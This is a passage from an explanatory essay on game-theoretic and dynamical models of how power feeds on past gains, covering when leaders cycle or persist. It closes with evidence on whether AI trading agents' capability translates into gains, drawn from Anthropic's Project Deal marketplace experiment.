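In the changing-rank model, payoffs change over time. A host that yields now may fight after the next ranking, and visitors that learn slowly will keep coming to it. With three visitors and *f* = 0.6, the host then earns 2.8 per round by fighting, compared with 2.2 when it yielded. As long as its visitors stay, aggression increases its lead, and the population looks like one in which the rich get richer.

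To test the effect of slower learning, Foley and colleagues reduced the discount rate for partner choice and left the rate for hawk and dove unchanged. A weight that receives no new payoffs takes about 4,600 rounds to lose 99% of its value at a tenth of the normal rate, and about 46,000 at a hundredth. Cycles became much longer, and some exceeded the million rounds of the simulation. At *f* = 0.4, this happened in 2.5% of runs at a tenth of the normal rate and in 25% at a hundredth. At *f* = 0.7, it happened in only 1% of runs even at a hundredth. Cycles were also somewhat longer in larger populations.

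The researchers conclude that cycles may be so long that they effectively disappear when power differs little between agents, when agents are slow to change partners, or both. They suggest that this could explain why the rich often get richer in the real world, even though people can in principle choose whom they deal with. Their results support this explanation best when both conditions hold. When winning gave a large advantage, almost all runs still completed their cycles within the simulation, even if agents were very slow to learn which partners to choose.

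A million rounds takes more than 2,700 years if agents meet once a day, but less than 12 days if they are programs that meet once a second. The explanation is also difficult to test, because a leader early in a slow cycle looks the same as a leader that will never fall. Evidence that wealth has lasted for decades fits both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the leader's partners are gradually leaving, and whether its strength would decline if they did.

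## When the feedback ends in lasting dominance

In the changing-rank model, a leader loses its visitors, then its income and finally its rank. In other models, power also depends on past gains, but the leader stays in the lead. Whether the leader falls or stays can depend on a single parameter that sets how much a group's existing power helps it gain more.

### The incumbency parameter

Tverskoi, Senthilnathan and Gavrilets (2021), in *The dynamics of cooperation, power, and inequality in a group-structured society*, model groups that produce resources together and compete over how to divide them. Each group holds a share of political power, and the shares add up to 1. Every time step has three stages:

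1. Each member decides whether to pay a cost to contribute to its own group's production.
2. Each group decides whether to keep its product or invest it in a joint project with other groups. Those that invest divide the project's output in proportion to their power.
3. All groups contest power. A group's new share is its effort divided by the total effort of all groups.

The formula for effort is

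effort = resources × (1 − *e* + *e* × power)

Here "resources" means everything the group has after the first two stages. The *incumbency parameter*, *e*, ranges from 0 to 1. Only resources count when *e* = 0, while at *e* = 1 resources and power multiply, so a rich group with little power has little success. Tverskoi and colleagues interpret a low value as the rule of law and other checks on the powerful. At a high value, powerful groups can bend the rules of the contest in their favour.

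*Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two players hold 60% and 40% of the power and each spends 10 points on the next contest. At *e* = 0 they end up with equal power because they spent the same amount. At *e* = 1 they keep their 60% and 40%. At *e* = 0.5 the formula gives about 53% and 47%, so the lead fades over several rounds.

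Incumbency therefore preserves a lead between equally rich players. If one of them is richer, it also enlarges the lead. Suppose two groups start with equal power and one always has 10% more resources than the other. The ratio of their powers then develops as follows:

| Incumbency parameter | Long-run power of the richer group relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.66 |
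| 0.99 | 10.1 |
| 1 | grows by 10% at every step, without limit |

At *e* = 0, the ratio reaches 1.10 in the first step and stays there. At *e* = 0.5, the richer group's extra power adds a little to its effort, so the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.14 and settles near 1.15. At *e* = 1, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 every step, reaching 1.21 after two steps and nearly 10 after 24. Most of the effect occurs at the very top of the range. Even at *e* = 0.9, a 10% advantage in resources gives the richer group less than twice its rival's power.

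Full incumbency also does not protect a leader that is poorer than its rival. At *e* = 1, a poorer group that begins with twice its rival's power falls behind at the eighth step. An incumbent in this example stays ahead only if its power also brings in resources.

In the full model it does, because a more powerful group takes more of the joint output. This creates a second feedback loop alongside the one that *e* controls. Tverskoi and colleagues derive the point at which the two together become too strong for equality to last. If all groups take part in the joint project and have equal power, this state is stable only when *e* is below

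*A* / (*A* + *Q*/*G*²)

where *A* is what each group has before it receives any joint output, *Q* is the total joint output and *G* is the number of groups.

If four groups have 10 units each and a joint output of 40, the limit is 0.8. As long as contributions stay fixed, a small lead in power shrinks by half at each step when *e* = 0, stays the same when *e* = 0.8 and grows by half when *e* = 1. If the joint output rises to 160, the limit falls to 0.5. More productive cooperation can make equality harder to maintain because a larger part of each group's resources depends on its power.

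### When one group stays on top

Tverskoi and colleagues ran each setting 100 or 200 times for 4,000 steps and measured the last 1,000. Most runs reached an equilibrium, with some groups in the joint project and others outside it. The same parameters often allowed several equilibria, and the starting conditions and chance determined which one a population reached. Coalition members all had equal power in some equilibria, but in others dominant members had more power than subordinate ones, even though every group had the same size and followed the same rules.

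As *e* increased, the coalition shrank because weak groups received too little of the joint output and did better by keeping their own product. At high values of *e*, one group quickly gained power and all the others left the project. The remaining group didn't necessarily hold all the power, since the others still had their own resources and took part in the contest.

Turnover among leading groups appeared mainly at low *e*, and only within certain ranges of the other parameters. In one example with four groups of ten members and *e* = 0.1, the number of contributors in each group kept rising and falling, and the group's power changed with that number. The coalition typically included every group, but the lead passed from one to another. The researchers compare this to changes of government in a democracy.

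At intermediate values, a different kind of cycle could occur, in which one group stayed dominant while its partners changed. The leader's growing power reduced what a weak partner received, until the partner left. Joint output then fell, and so did the leader's resources and power. This made the project attractive again to the strongest outsider, which joined, and the process repeated. An observer who saw only the changing coalition might wrongly conclude that power was circulating.

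When *e* was low, a more valuable joint project drew more groups into the coalition. At intermediate *e*, raising the project's value did so only up to a point, after which the coalition shrank to a single group. One would expect this from the stability limit above, since a larger joint output makes power more rewarding.

Dominance wasn't always wasteful. Among groups of equal size, joint output was highest when every group took part and one dominant group contributed far more than the rest. A coalition of equals also produced a lot, but not the maximum.

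When groups differed in size, the largest usually led the coalition. But if members had to divide the group's income, each person in a very large group received little and had less reason to contribute. Cooperation inside the group could then break down, and the group would leave the joint project and lose power.

The model assumes that groups and individuals choose whatever pays best at the moment, which favours stable hierarchies. Some subordinate groups stay in the coalition even when groups outside it have more power, because leaving would pay only if their members also began to contribute more, and no one plans two steps ahead. Tverskoi and colleagues expect that some of these equilibria would disappear if agents had foresight. The model also keeps *e* constant, though they note that it could instead change in response to events in the society. A leader that could raise *e* while it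 was ahead might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

### Collapse without a change of leader

Cycles were much more common in earlier models that treated each faction as a single actor. Lawson and Oak (2014) built one such model in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* to explain why powerful states can collapse suddenly. Every faction receives the same raw resources. Factions that cooperate pool theirs and divide the total according to power, while those that defect keep their own and incur a penalty. Defecting also raises a faction's power. This increase represents the political standing it gains by rebelling.

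The model moves through four phases. During cooperation, power becomes concentrated in the leading factions until a weak faction defects. This leaves the remaining cooperators worse off, and if enough of them are also weak, more defect in a cascade. The state is therefore most fragile when its leader is strongest. While most factions are defecting, power becomes more equal, and once it is equal enough, the factions return to cooperation almost as quickly as they left.

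Yet in the basic version, the leading faction never changes, even as cooperation and inequality rise and fall. It starts as the most powerful, always cooperates and still leads after every collapse. Lawson and Oak found turnover only when they altered the model, for example by adding moderate random changes to power or to the factions' decisions. Too much randomness in power prevented states from forming or collapsing in a coordinated way.

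Houle and colleagues extended this approach with factions that compete for the power to change how they divide their joint product. According to Tverskoi and colleagues, this model has three possible outcomes: cooperation disappears completely, a stable hierarchy forms and its leader persists, or turnover is continuous and cooperation, power and inequality cycle.

Tverskoi and colleagues never saw the large, continuous cycles of cooperation and defection that were common in the two earlier models. They attribute this to having each member of a faction decide independently, whereas in the earlier models all members in effect act at once. With independent decisions, a group's effort can change gradually, and some members' changes offset others'. They conclude that this independence makes a society more stable.

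The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too. In Lawson and Oak's model, defection directly earns power, which works against any lasting concentration of power. A cleaner test would change only whether members act together. The result would matter for AI agents because many copies of one system might respond to an event in the same way at the same time.

### Incumbency in the laboratory

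Rosokha and colleagues tested the incumbency parameter on 288 people at Purdue University. Each match had three players, and each player was either one person or a pair who decided together. In every round, a player could take a safe 60 points or join a collective project. With equal power, players got 110 points each if all three joined and 50 each if two did, while a player who joined alone got 40. They could then spend any of their points on power, which determined how they would divide the next round's project. Each round had a one-in-eight chance of being the last, so a match lasted eight rounds on average.

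Some sessions used *e* = 0 and others *e* = 1. The researchers had calculated that cooperation among all three players would become unstable when *e* was above 0.75. Above that value, a player with slightly more power has reason to spend more on the contest, and weaker players spend less until they would do better to leave the project.

As predicted, people cooperated less when incumbency was strong. Individuals cooperated in 50.8% of decisions at *e* = 0, and the rate at *e* = 1 was 22 percentage points lower with controls for experience and background. The gap was 18 points in the first round of a match and 27 points from the fifth round on, which fits the idea that unequal power builds up and drives weaker players away. Among pairs, the estimates imply a drop of about 9 points, partly because pairs already cooperated less at *e* = 0.

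Cooperation also declined within matches at *e* = 0, so incumbency wasn't the only cause of the breakdown. Across all treatments, players cooperated again only 81% of the time after everyone had cooperated, but defected again 97% of the time after everyone had defected. The researchers expected players to stop spending on power at *e* = 1, since there would be no joint output left to divide, but incumbency did not clearly reduce spending.

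These results are better evidence about cooperation than about lasting dominance. The main outcomes were whether players joined the project and how much they spent, not how long the same player stayed dominant. Eight rounds is also a short time for a lead to build up. In the earlier example with *e* = 1, a 10% advantage in resources produces a power ratio of only 2.1 to 1 after eight steps.

Competing for power can reduce cooperation even when incumbents have no advantage. In a companion experiment, *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated collective action* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), players cooperated much less when they could spend freely on power than when the rules fixed their spending at 10% of earnings. When they could spend freely and the benefit from cooperation was large, the average cooperation rate was 69.7% with two players and 24.9% with four.

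Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way. Houle and colleagues compared the predictions of their faction model with data on inequality and social unrest in 75 countries from 1991 to 2016. Rosokha and colleagues report that a measure of the rule of law was a strong indicator of where cooperation broke down. This evidence can't establish the cause, because countries with a weak rule of law also differ from others in many ways that the model leaves out.

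### When fair bets produce one owner

One agent can end up owning everything even if wealth gives no advantage in any single encounter. In the *yard-sale model*, randomly chosen pairs of agents repeatedly bet a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth on a fair coin flip. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes a proof that inequality in this model keeps rising until one agent holds all the wealth.

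For example, suppose two agents have 100 each and bet 20% of the poorer one's wealth. The first agent wins, so they now have 120 and 80, and the next bet is 16. If the second agent wins this time, the first has 104 and the second has 96. Each has won once, but the first agent is still ahead because the second bet was smaller. If the first agent wins again, the gap widens to 136 and 64. Every bet is fair on average, but the richer agent always risks a smaller part of its wealth and can survive a longer run of losses.

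Redistribution can prevent one agent from ending up with all the wealth. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) describes a version in which all agents pay the same proportion of their wealth and each receives an equal share of what is collected. The rich then pay more than they receive, and the population settles into a steady distribution of wealth.

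Boghosian and colleagues next added what they call *wealth-attained advantage*, which raises the richer agent's chance of winning above one half by an amount that grows with the difference in wealth. This makes power endogenous. In a very large population, a single agent, the *oligarch*, holds a substantial part of the wealth if this advantage is stronger than redistribution when both are measured on the same scale. If redistribution is stronger, no agent does.

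The oligarch's share starts at zero at the threshold and rises continuously as the advantage increases. The distribution of wealth among everyone else looks much as it did before. An earlier model gave the richer agent the same extra chance of winning however small the difference in wealth. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) explains that this earlier model jumps at the threshold to a state in which one agent holds everything. The effect therefore depends on more than the strength of the advantage, and is much more abrupt when a narrow lead secures the full advantage than when the advantage grows with the lead.

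In the model of Foley and colleagues, a narrow leader also gets the full benefit of rank, but the leader falls. The yard-sale model resembles their random-meeting case, in which the strongest agents stay strong, because its agents meet at random and can't avoid a rich opponent.

The equations in the yard-sale work describe how many agents have each level of wealth but don't track individuals. Below the threshold, the distribution can be steady while individual agents move up and down. Constant inequality is therefore not evidence that the same agents stay the richest.

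### From temporary to permanent leaders

Leaders can stay dominant even when individuals freely choose their partners. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) simulates 50 individuals who hold different amounts of *status*, which stands for money, land, authority and other resources. Each individual maintains relationships with three partners it chooses, and any number of others may also choose it.

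At each step, individuals divide a fifth of their status equally among their relationships. The two sides of each relationship then split their combined contributions. The one who was chosen gets a fraction *q*, and the one who did the choosing gets the rest. If each side contributes 0.01 and *q* is 0.53, the chosen one receives 0.0106 and the chooser receives 0.0094. Half the time, individuals then replace the least valuable of the relationships they chose with a new one picked at random.

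These small differences change the whole structure of power. At low *q*, no one stands out for long. As *q* increases, one individual rises far above the others, then loses its status and gives way to another. Bryden and colleagues call this a "riches-to-rags" pattern. At *q* = 0.532, exactly one individual was above the paper's threshold for leadership in 98% of time steps, but the average leader stayed there for only about 7,000 of the run's 2 million steps, or 0.35%.

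As *q* increased further, leaders lasted longer, until one was effectively permanent. At still higher values, a second leader appeared, at first temporarily and then permanently. When each individual had more relationships, these changes began at lower values of *q*, so it took less inequality in each relationship to produce a lasting leader.

Partner choice supports the leader here because individuals keep the relationships that are worth most to them. A high-status partner can contribute so much that the relationship is still worth keeping on unequal terms. In the changing-rank model, by contrast, a visitor gets nothing from a stronger host that fights.

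"Permanent" in these results means that no new leader was likely to emerge in runs of up to 5 million steps. The simulations can't completely rule out very slow turnover, and long cycles create the same difficulty in the work of Foley and colleagues. The model is also only a rough guide to real societies. Bryden and colleagues suggest that stores of food and better weapons made relationships more unequal in the Neolithic period. They choose parameters that give plausible timescales but don't test the model against measured data.

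### Resting points with several winners or none

A population can also stabilise without a single dominant agent. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* presents a model of allied and enemy countries that always converges. Each country divides its power between protecting itself, supporting allies and attacking enemies. On its turn, a safe country gains one unit of power, up to a fixed cap, and one in danger loses a unit. A country whose defence exactly balances the attacks on it keeps the same amount of power.

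Under these rules, every safe country at a resting point has reached the cap, and every country in danger has lost all its power. Several countries can share the top position. But if all are enemies and one is stronger than all the others combined, only that one is safe, because it can defend itself against everyone while threatening each of them.

The cap and the fixed alliances both help produce this result. Without a cap, a safe country would keep growing and never settle. If alliances could change, weaker countries might join forces against a leader. The paper also reports simulations with more gradual, random changes in power. These all settled too, although the proof covers only the original rules.

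The evidence that real power works this way is weaker than it looks. The model correctly predicted whether a country's GDP would rise the following year about 81% of the time for 1955 to 2002. But GDP rises in most countries in most years, so a rule that always predicted growth might have done about as well.

Past gains can also make a type of behaviour, rather than an agent, dominant. *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2026) models players in a ring who either cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give each neighbour a benefit of 1, and players tend to copy whichever neighbour is earning more. The new element is that both amounts are proportional to the accumulated wealth of the poorer player in each pair.

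If wealth had no effect, cooperation would spread only when *c* was below 0.5. A player at the border between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors has one neighbor of each kind. The cooperating neighbor has cooperators on both sides and earns 2(1 − *c*), while the defecting neighbor exploits one cooperator and earns 1. These earnings are equal at *c* = 0.5.

When wealth counts, the limit rises to about 0.695 under the paper's main settings. Cooperators grow richer by dealing with each other, while defectors surrounded by defectors earn nothing. At *c* = 0.68, defectors gain ground at first, but their advance slows as players on the cooperative side become wealthier. For cooperation to start spreading again, each player near the border has to be about 1.56 times as rich as the next one towards the defectors. Once the border has stalled for long enough, the ratio exceeds this level,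 and cooperators usually take over the whole ring. More randomness in whom players copy makes this more likely, because the border stays in place longer and the wealth gap there has more time to grow.

Every run ended with all players cooperating or all defecting. Either result is final, because players only copy their neighbours and a strategy that has disappeared can't return. If players sometimes experimented, as Foley and colleagues' agents do, a takeover might not be permanent. Cooperation also doesn't make players equally wealthy. Those who cooperate from the start become exponentially richer, while those who keep defecting keep only the wealth they began with. Players who switch to cooperation later have much less time to catch up.

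## Why some feedback loops cycle and others do not

Power depends on past gains both in the rank cycle and in the models with lasting leaders, so this dependence alone can't explain why some populations cycle. Self-reinforcement by itself produces runaway growth, because a lead brings gains that enlarge it. A cycle also needs a counter-force that arrives late or builds up slowly. One that acted at once would bring a rising agent back to balance without overshooting. In the model of Foley and colleagues, the counter-force is avoidance, which visitors learn only by losing fights.

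### A two-variable illustration

The equations below are an illustration, not a model from the literature. They describe an agent's power and how much others avoid that agent. Both are measured as deviations from the levels at which neither would change.

rate of change of power = *g* × power − avoidance

rate of change of avoidance = power − 0.5 × avoidance

The number *g* is the strength of self-reinforcement. Raising it has a similar effect to raising the incumbency parameter, because existing power then counts for more. Avoidance builds up while power is above balance, and half of the existing avoidance fades per unit of time.

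| *g* | What happens after a small disturbance |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Power swings around the balance and settles. Each peak is about 37% as high as the one before. |
| 0.8 | The swings grow. Each peak is about 3.5 times as high as the one before. |
| 2.5 | Power runs away without swinging, and eventually multiplies by about 8 per unit of time. |

Suppose *g* is 0.8 and power starts 1 above balance, with avoidance at its balance level. Power first rises to about 1.5 above balance, because avoidance has not yet built up. By time 3 power has fallen back to balance, but avoidance is about 1.6 above its balance level and keeps pushing power down. Power drops well below balance, avoidance fades, and power then recovers to a higher peak than the first.

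These swings occur because avoidance adjusts slowly to changes in power. If power stayed constant, avoidance would eventually reach twice the level of power. If avoidance always reached that level immediately, power would change at a rate of (*g* − 2) × power, and at *g* = 0.8 it would return smoothly to balance.

The swings die out when *g* is below 0.5, the rate at which avoidance fades. They grow when *g* is between 0.5 and 1.5, and above 1.5 power runs away. Between 1.5 and 2, avoidance would be strong enough to stop the growth if it could catch up, but power grows too fast. Above 2, avoidance is too weak even at full strength. Power can also run away downwards, so an agent that starts slightly below balance keeps losing power.

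In these equations, growing swings have no upper limit. Real power can't fall below zero, and no agent's share can exceed 100%. These limits might keep the swings at a constant size, or a large swing might carry the population into a state it can't leave. The linear equations don't show which of these would happen.

### A correction that arrives late

A fixed delay can cause swings even without self-reinforcement. Suppose *x* is a deviation from balance, and a correction of strength *k* responds to the deviation as it was a time *T* ago:

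d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *T*)

The outcome depends only on *kT*, the strength of the correction multiplied by the delay. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out the cases, shown here with delays for *k* = 0.1 per day. At that strength, each day's correction is a tenth of the deviation *T* days earlier.

| *kT* | Behaviour | Delay at *k* = 0.1 per day |
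|---|---|---|
| up to about 0.37 (1/*e*) | returns smoothly | up to 3.7 days |
| about 0.37 to 1.57 (π/2) | swings and settles | 3.7 to 15.7 days |
| above about 1.57 | swings ever wider | more than 15.7 days |

(In the table, *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the incumbency parameter.)

*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives both limits in short, elementary calculations. A smooth return at a constant rate *m* requires *m* = *k* × *e*^(*mT*), which no value of *m* satisfies once *kT* exceeds 1/*e*.

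At the upper limit, the swings keep the same size. If the deviation follows the curve cos(*kt*), its rate of change is −*k* sin(*kt*). The delayed correction matches this if it lags by a quarter of a cycle, which makes it strongest just as the deviation passes through zero and no correction is needed. A full cycle lasts 2π/*k*, so the delay is π/(2*k*) and *kT* is π/2. The period is therefore four times the delay, as *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) also notes. With *k* = 0.1 and a delay of 15.7 days, each cycle takes about 63 days.

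The stronger the correction, the shorter the delay at which swings start to grow. With a delay of 10 days, a strength of 0.1 gives *kT* = 1 and the swings die out. Doubling the strength gives *kT* = 2 and the swings grow. Any overseer who reacts forcefully to old measurements risks causing growing swings like these.

Small swings begin to grow at the upper limit, but the limit doesn't determine how large they become. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) uses an equation in which the correction depends on the sine of an earlier angle. For small angles this correction is almost the same as under the linear rule, but the sine never exceeds 1, so the correction can't keep growing with the deviation.

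### Games that change their own payoffs

Several published models combine self-reinforcement with a slow counter-force. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) uses a shared environment, such as a pasture, as the slow variable. Cooperators restore it and defectors degrade it. When the environment is rich, agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, but this ranking reverses when the environment is depleted.

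The population therefore cycles. Cooperators spread while the environment is poor and restore it, then defectors take over and degrade it again. In the simplest version, the payoff advantages in the two environments are equal and opposite, and the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. If cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors degrade it, the balance point is one third cooperators and an environment halfway between poor and rich. A population that starts elsewhere circles this point without approaching it.

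With less symmetrical payoffs, the swings can grow or die out. The condition is easiest to understand in terms introduced by Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. In a rich environment, an agent may gain by being the first to exploit it ("lead a gold rush") or by joining once everyone else has done so ("follow a gold rush"). In a poor environment, there are matching incentives to lead or follow a move towards restraint. When all four incentives are positive, the swings in the model of Weitz and colleagues grow if

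product of the two incentives to follow > product of the two incentives to lead

This is a form of self-reinforcement, because a behaviour then tends to yield a higher payoff once others have adopted it. If the inequality is reversed, the population settles on a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Tilman and colleagues find that cycles require the same inequality when all four incentives are positive, but the environment must also change slowly enough compared with behaviour. Weitz and colleagues found no such limit. Tilman and colleagues attribute the difference to how the environment changes by itself. In their main models it regrows like a fish stock or decays like a pollutant, while in Weitz and colleagues' model it changes only because of what agents do.

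In the two-variable illustration, the swings grow only if self-reinforcement is stronger than the fading of avoidance. An environment that moves towards its own resting level also damps swings, and a faster environment damps them more. In one example from Tilman and colleagues, the incentives to follow are 1 and 3 and the incentives to lead are 2 and 1, so the products are 3 and 2. A calculation from their equations shows that the population cycles only if the environment's speed relative to behaviour, in the model's units, is below about 0.065.

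In the same analysis, the simplest model of harvesting never produces a lasting cycle in which fishers overfish, cut back when stocks collapse and start again when stocks recover. The reward for extra effort depends on the size of the stock but not on how many others are making the effort, so nothing reinforces the swings. Letting prices fall as catches rise didn't produce cycles either, because the price affects all fishers alike. Cycles did appear when fishers became more efficient at a method as more of them used it.

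A counter-force can also be too slow to produce a cycle. In another example, no agent gains by being the first to exploit a rich environment, so a population of only restrained agents is stable. If the environment responds quickly, the population can also settle on a mix of restrained and exploitative agents. At intermediate speeds, it can cycle, depending on where it starts. If the environment responds more slowly still, the cycle disappears and every starting point leads to restraint.

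To produce cycles, feedback also has to change which strategy is better. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics for Two Interacting Populations under Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Gao and Cao, 2018) gives a hawk-dove example in which the environment alters the payoffs but each population's better strategy stays the same. Each population ends up using only that strategy. The paper's simulations showed closed loops when the payoffs were like those of Weitz and colleagues, where changes in the environment reverse which strategy is better.

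Whether a population cycles depends on how its agents learn as well as on their incentives. *The madness of people* (2023) studies an environmental game in which agents who imitate successful behaviour always end up defecting, and the resource collapses. The paper then replaces imitation with a rule under which agents usually, but not always, choose what pays best. As they choose more accurately, the result changes from collapse to a steady resource, then to cycles, and finally back to collapse.

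### Feedback with and without delay

Payoffs can also depend directly on what the population does, without a separate environment. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) models this by mixing two games. If 30% of agents cooperate, each payoff is 70% of its value in the first game plus 30% of its value in the second. Behaviour follows the replicator equation.

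When the feedback is immediate, the outcome depends on whether more cooperation encourages defection or further cooperation. If the second game is a prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation makes defection more tempting. The population then settles at a stable level of cooperation if the first game rewards those who cooperate when few others do. If the second game instead favours cooperation, more cooperation makes cooperating still more rewarding, and the population ends up with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting.

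Quetti and colleagues next let payoffs depend on the level of cooperation a time *T* earlier. In one example, cooperation settles at about 44% when feedback is immediate. Near that level, small deviations follow

rate of change = 0.028 × current deviation − 0.441 × deviation a time *T* ago

The value 0.028 indicates weak self-reinforcement. If the payoffs were frozen at the balance point, the game would be a *stag hunt*, in which cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate, and the population would end up either all cooperating or all defecting. The much stronger correction prevents this as long as it comes soon enough.

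With the correction alone, the limit of π/2 would correspond to a maximum stable delay of about 3.56 time units. The self-reinforcement lowers this to 3.43. At longer delays the balance is unstable. In the full model, the population then approaches a cycle of constant size, and longer delays produce larger cycles. In the linear equation, the swings would keep widening.

Delay has no such effect when a rise in cooperation favours further cooperation, because there is no stable mixture for it to disturb. The population still ends up at one extreme. Quetti and colleagues suggest that feedback could be delayed on online platforms, since platforms revise moderation rules only after a period of monitoring. The researchers don't test the model against data from any platform.

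### Cycles of other kinds

The cycles in these models respond differently to shocks. In the simplest game of Weitz and colleagues, the starting point sets the size of the cycle, so a single shock would move the population to a larger or smaller cycle, where it would stay. The delayed feedback of Quetti and colleagues produces a *limit cycle*, which a population returns to after a small shock.

When the swings grow in the model of Weitz and colleagues, they approach a *heteroclinic cycle*. The population gets closer and closer to extreme states, such as all defectors in a ruined environment, and stays longer near each one before moving on. These pauses can look permanent, as the slowest rank cycles can.

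Chance can also cause cycle-like swings in a population that would otherwise settle. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. Under some conditions, the swings in an infinitely large population die out and it settles into a steady mixture of strategies. In a finite population, random changes in the number of agents using each strategy keep restarting the swings, which produces a *quasi-cycle*, a fairly regular rise and fall of cooperation.

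Population size helps distinguish true cycles from quasi-cycles. As a population grows, random changes average out, so quasi-cycles shrink relative to the population while true cycles remain. The rank cycle of Foley and colleagues also needs random mistakes, but noise alone can't explain it, because the same mistakes cause no rank changes when fighting has a lower payoff than yielding.

Another kind of cycle requires no change in anyone's power. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, so when one becomes common, the strategy that beats it spreads. Always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat can follow each other in this way. Defectors exploit unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat does better than defection once enough agents use it, and unconditional cooperators then do slightly better than tit-for-tat because they don't have to keep track of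 a partner's moves.

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) shows that rock-paper-scissors can produce any of the three true cycles. If the winner of an encounter directly replaces the loser, the population follows closed loops whose size depends on the starting point. If the winner only removes the loser and the survivors reproduce to fill the empty places, the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle. Adding a little random switching between strategies turns this into a limit cycle, and more switching produces a steady mixture. When removal and reproduction both occur at a rate of 1, the shift from limit cycle to steady mixture happens at a switching rate of 1/24.

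In a finite population without such switching, the closed loops and heteroclinic cycles found in the equations eventually end. Chance eliminates two of the strategies, leaving one, after an average time roughly proportional to population size. Where winners directly replace losers at different rates, the survivor is most often the strategy that replaces losers most slowly.

The mechanisms can also occur together. *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma* (Shuvo and Kabir, 2024) adds a changing environment to a game with a rock-paper-scissors structure. The model produces steady coexistence, cycles or chaos, depending on the strength of the feedback.

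### What the non-convergence theorem proves

Even when payoffs never change, learning need not lead to a Nash equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that for some games no learning dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria in a strict sense. "Dynamics" here means a continuous, deterministic rule that takes every combination of strategies to the next one and never moves players away from an equilibrium. The rule converges in this sense if some quantity falls whenever players are not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria connected to each other.

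The proof uses a game in which two players have three options each and the equilibria form a closed loop. The space of possible strategies has no hole. If every path led steadily down to the loop, following the paths would continuously shrink the whole space onto a thin band around the loop. Continuous shrinking can't create the hole in the middle of that band, so not every path can lead steadily down to the loop.

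The theorem does not show that learners can never reach equilibrium in such a game. For example, the equilibria could form the rim of a disc, with every point inside moving straight up until it reaches the rim and points on the rim staying still. Every path then ends at an equilibrium, but the lower rim is unstable because a small nudge inwards sends a point across to the top. With tiny errors, the point could drift back along the rim and cross again. The definition excludes rules that allow this kind of circling.

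Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the theorem depends on both this strict definition and an unusual game. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and convergent dynamics exist because players could choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they would first have to find it, and no known method does that efficiently for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule can be both easy to compute at each step and certain to reach equilibrium in every game. This conjecture is more relevant to real learners than the theorem is, but they have proved it only for certain kinds of rule.

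Milionis and colleagues also extend their result to approximate equilibria and to a wider set of games, but only by assuming that players stop at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance. For example, players who jumped to random strategies would eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though this could take an extremely long time. The result requires further assumptions for learners with memory.

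*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result on simple rules reaching equilibria in which no player chooses at random. The result covers games with at least three players (and at least three options each if there are exactly three). But many games are easier, because one simple rule almost surely reaches such an equilibrium whenever, from every starting point, some sequence of best replies leads to one.

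None of these results shows that a population whose power keeps changing must cycle. The theorem of Milionis and colleagues concerns games with fixed payoffs, and a system that fails to converge in their sense need not rise and fall regularly.

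## Whether an AI system's gains make it more capable

Every model of endogenous power assumes that an agent's gains make it stronger. For AI systems, this requires that more capable systems gain more and that those gains then make them more capable. Experiments support the first condition, but there is much less evidence for the second.

An AI system can become more powerful without becoming more capable. Its *capability* is what it can achieve under equal conditions, such as the price it can get when both sides have the same budget and information. Its power also depends on its money, reputation and rivals.

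### From capability to gains

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company let AI agents trade its employees' belongings in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees each received $100 and told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised and haggled in a workplace chat channel without consulting the employees. In the market where people exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

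All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. The researchers ran three other markets at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

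Participants got their models at random, so the extra deals are good evidence that the model itself made a difference. The price differences are less certain, since only completed deals have prices and Opus may have found better opportunities. The participants were also volunteers from one company, trading for small sums in a friendly market.

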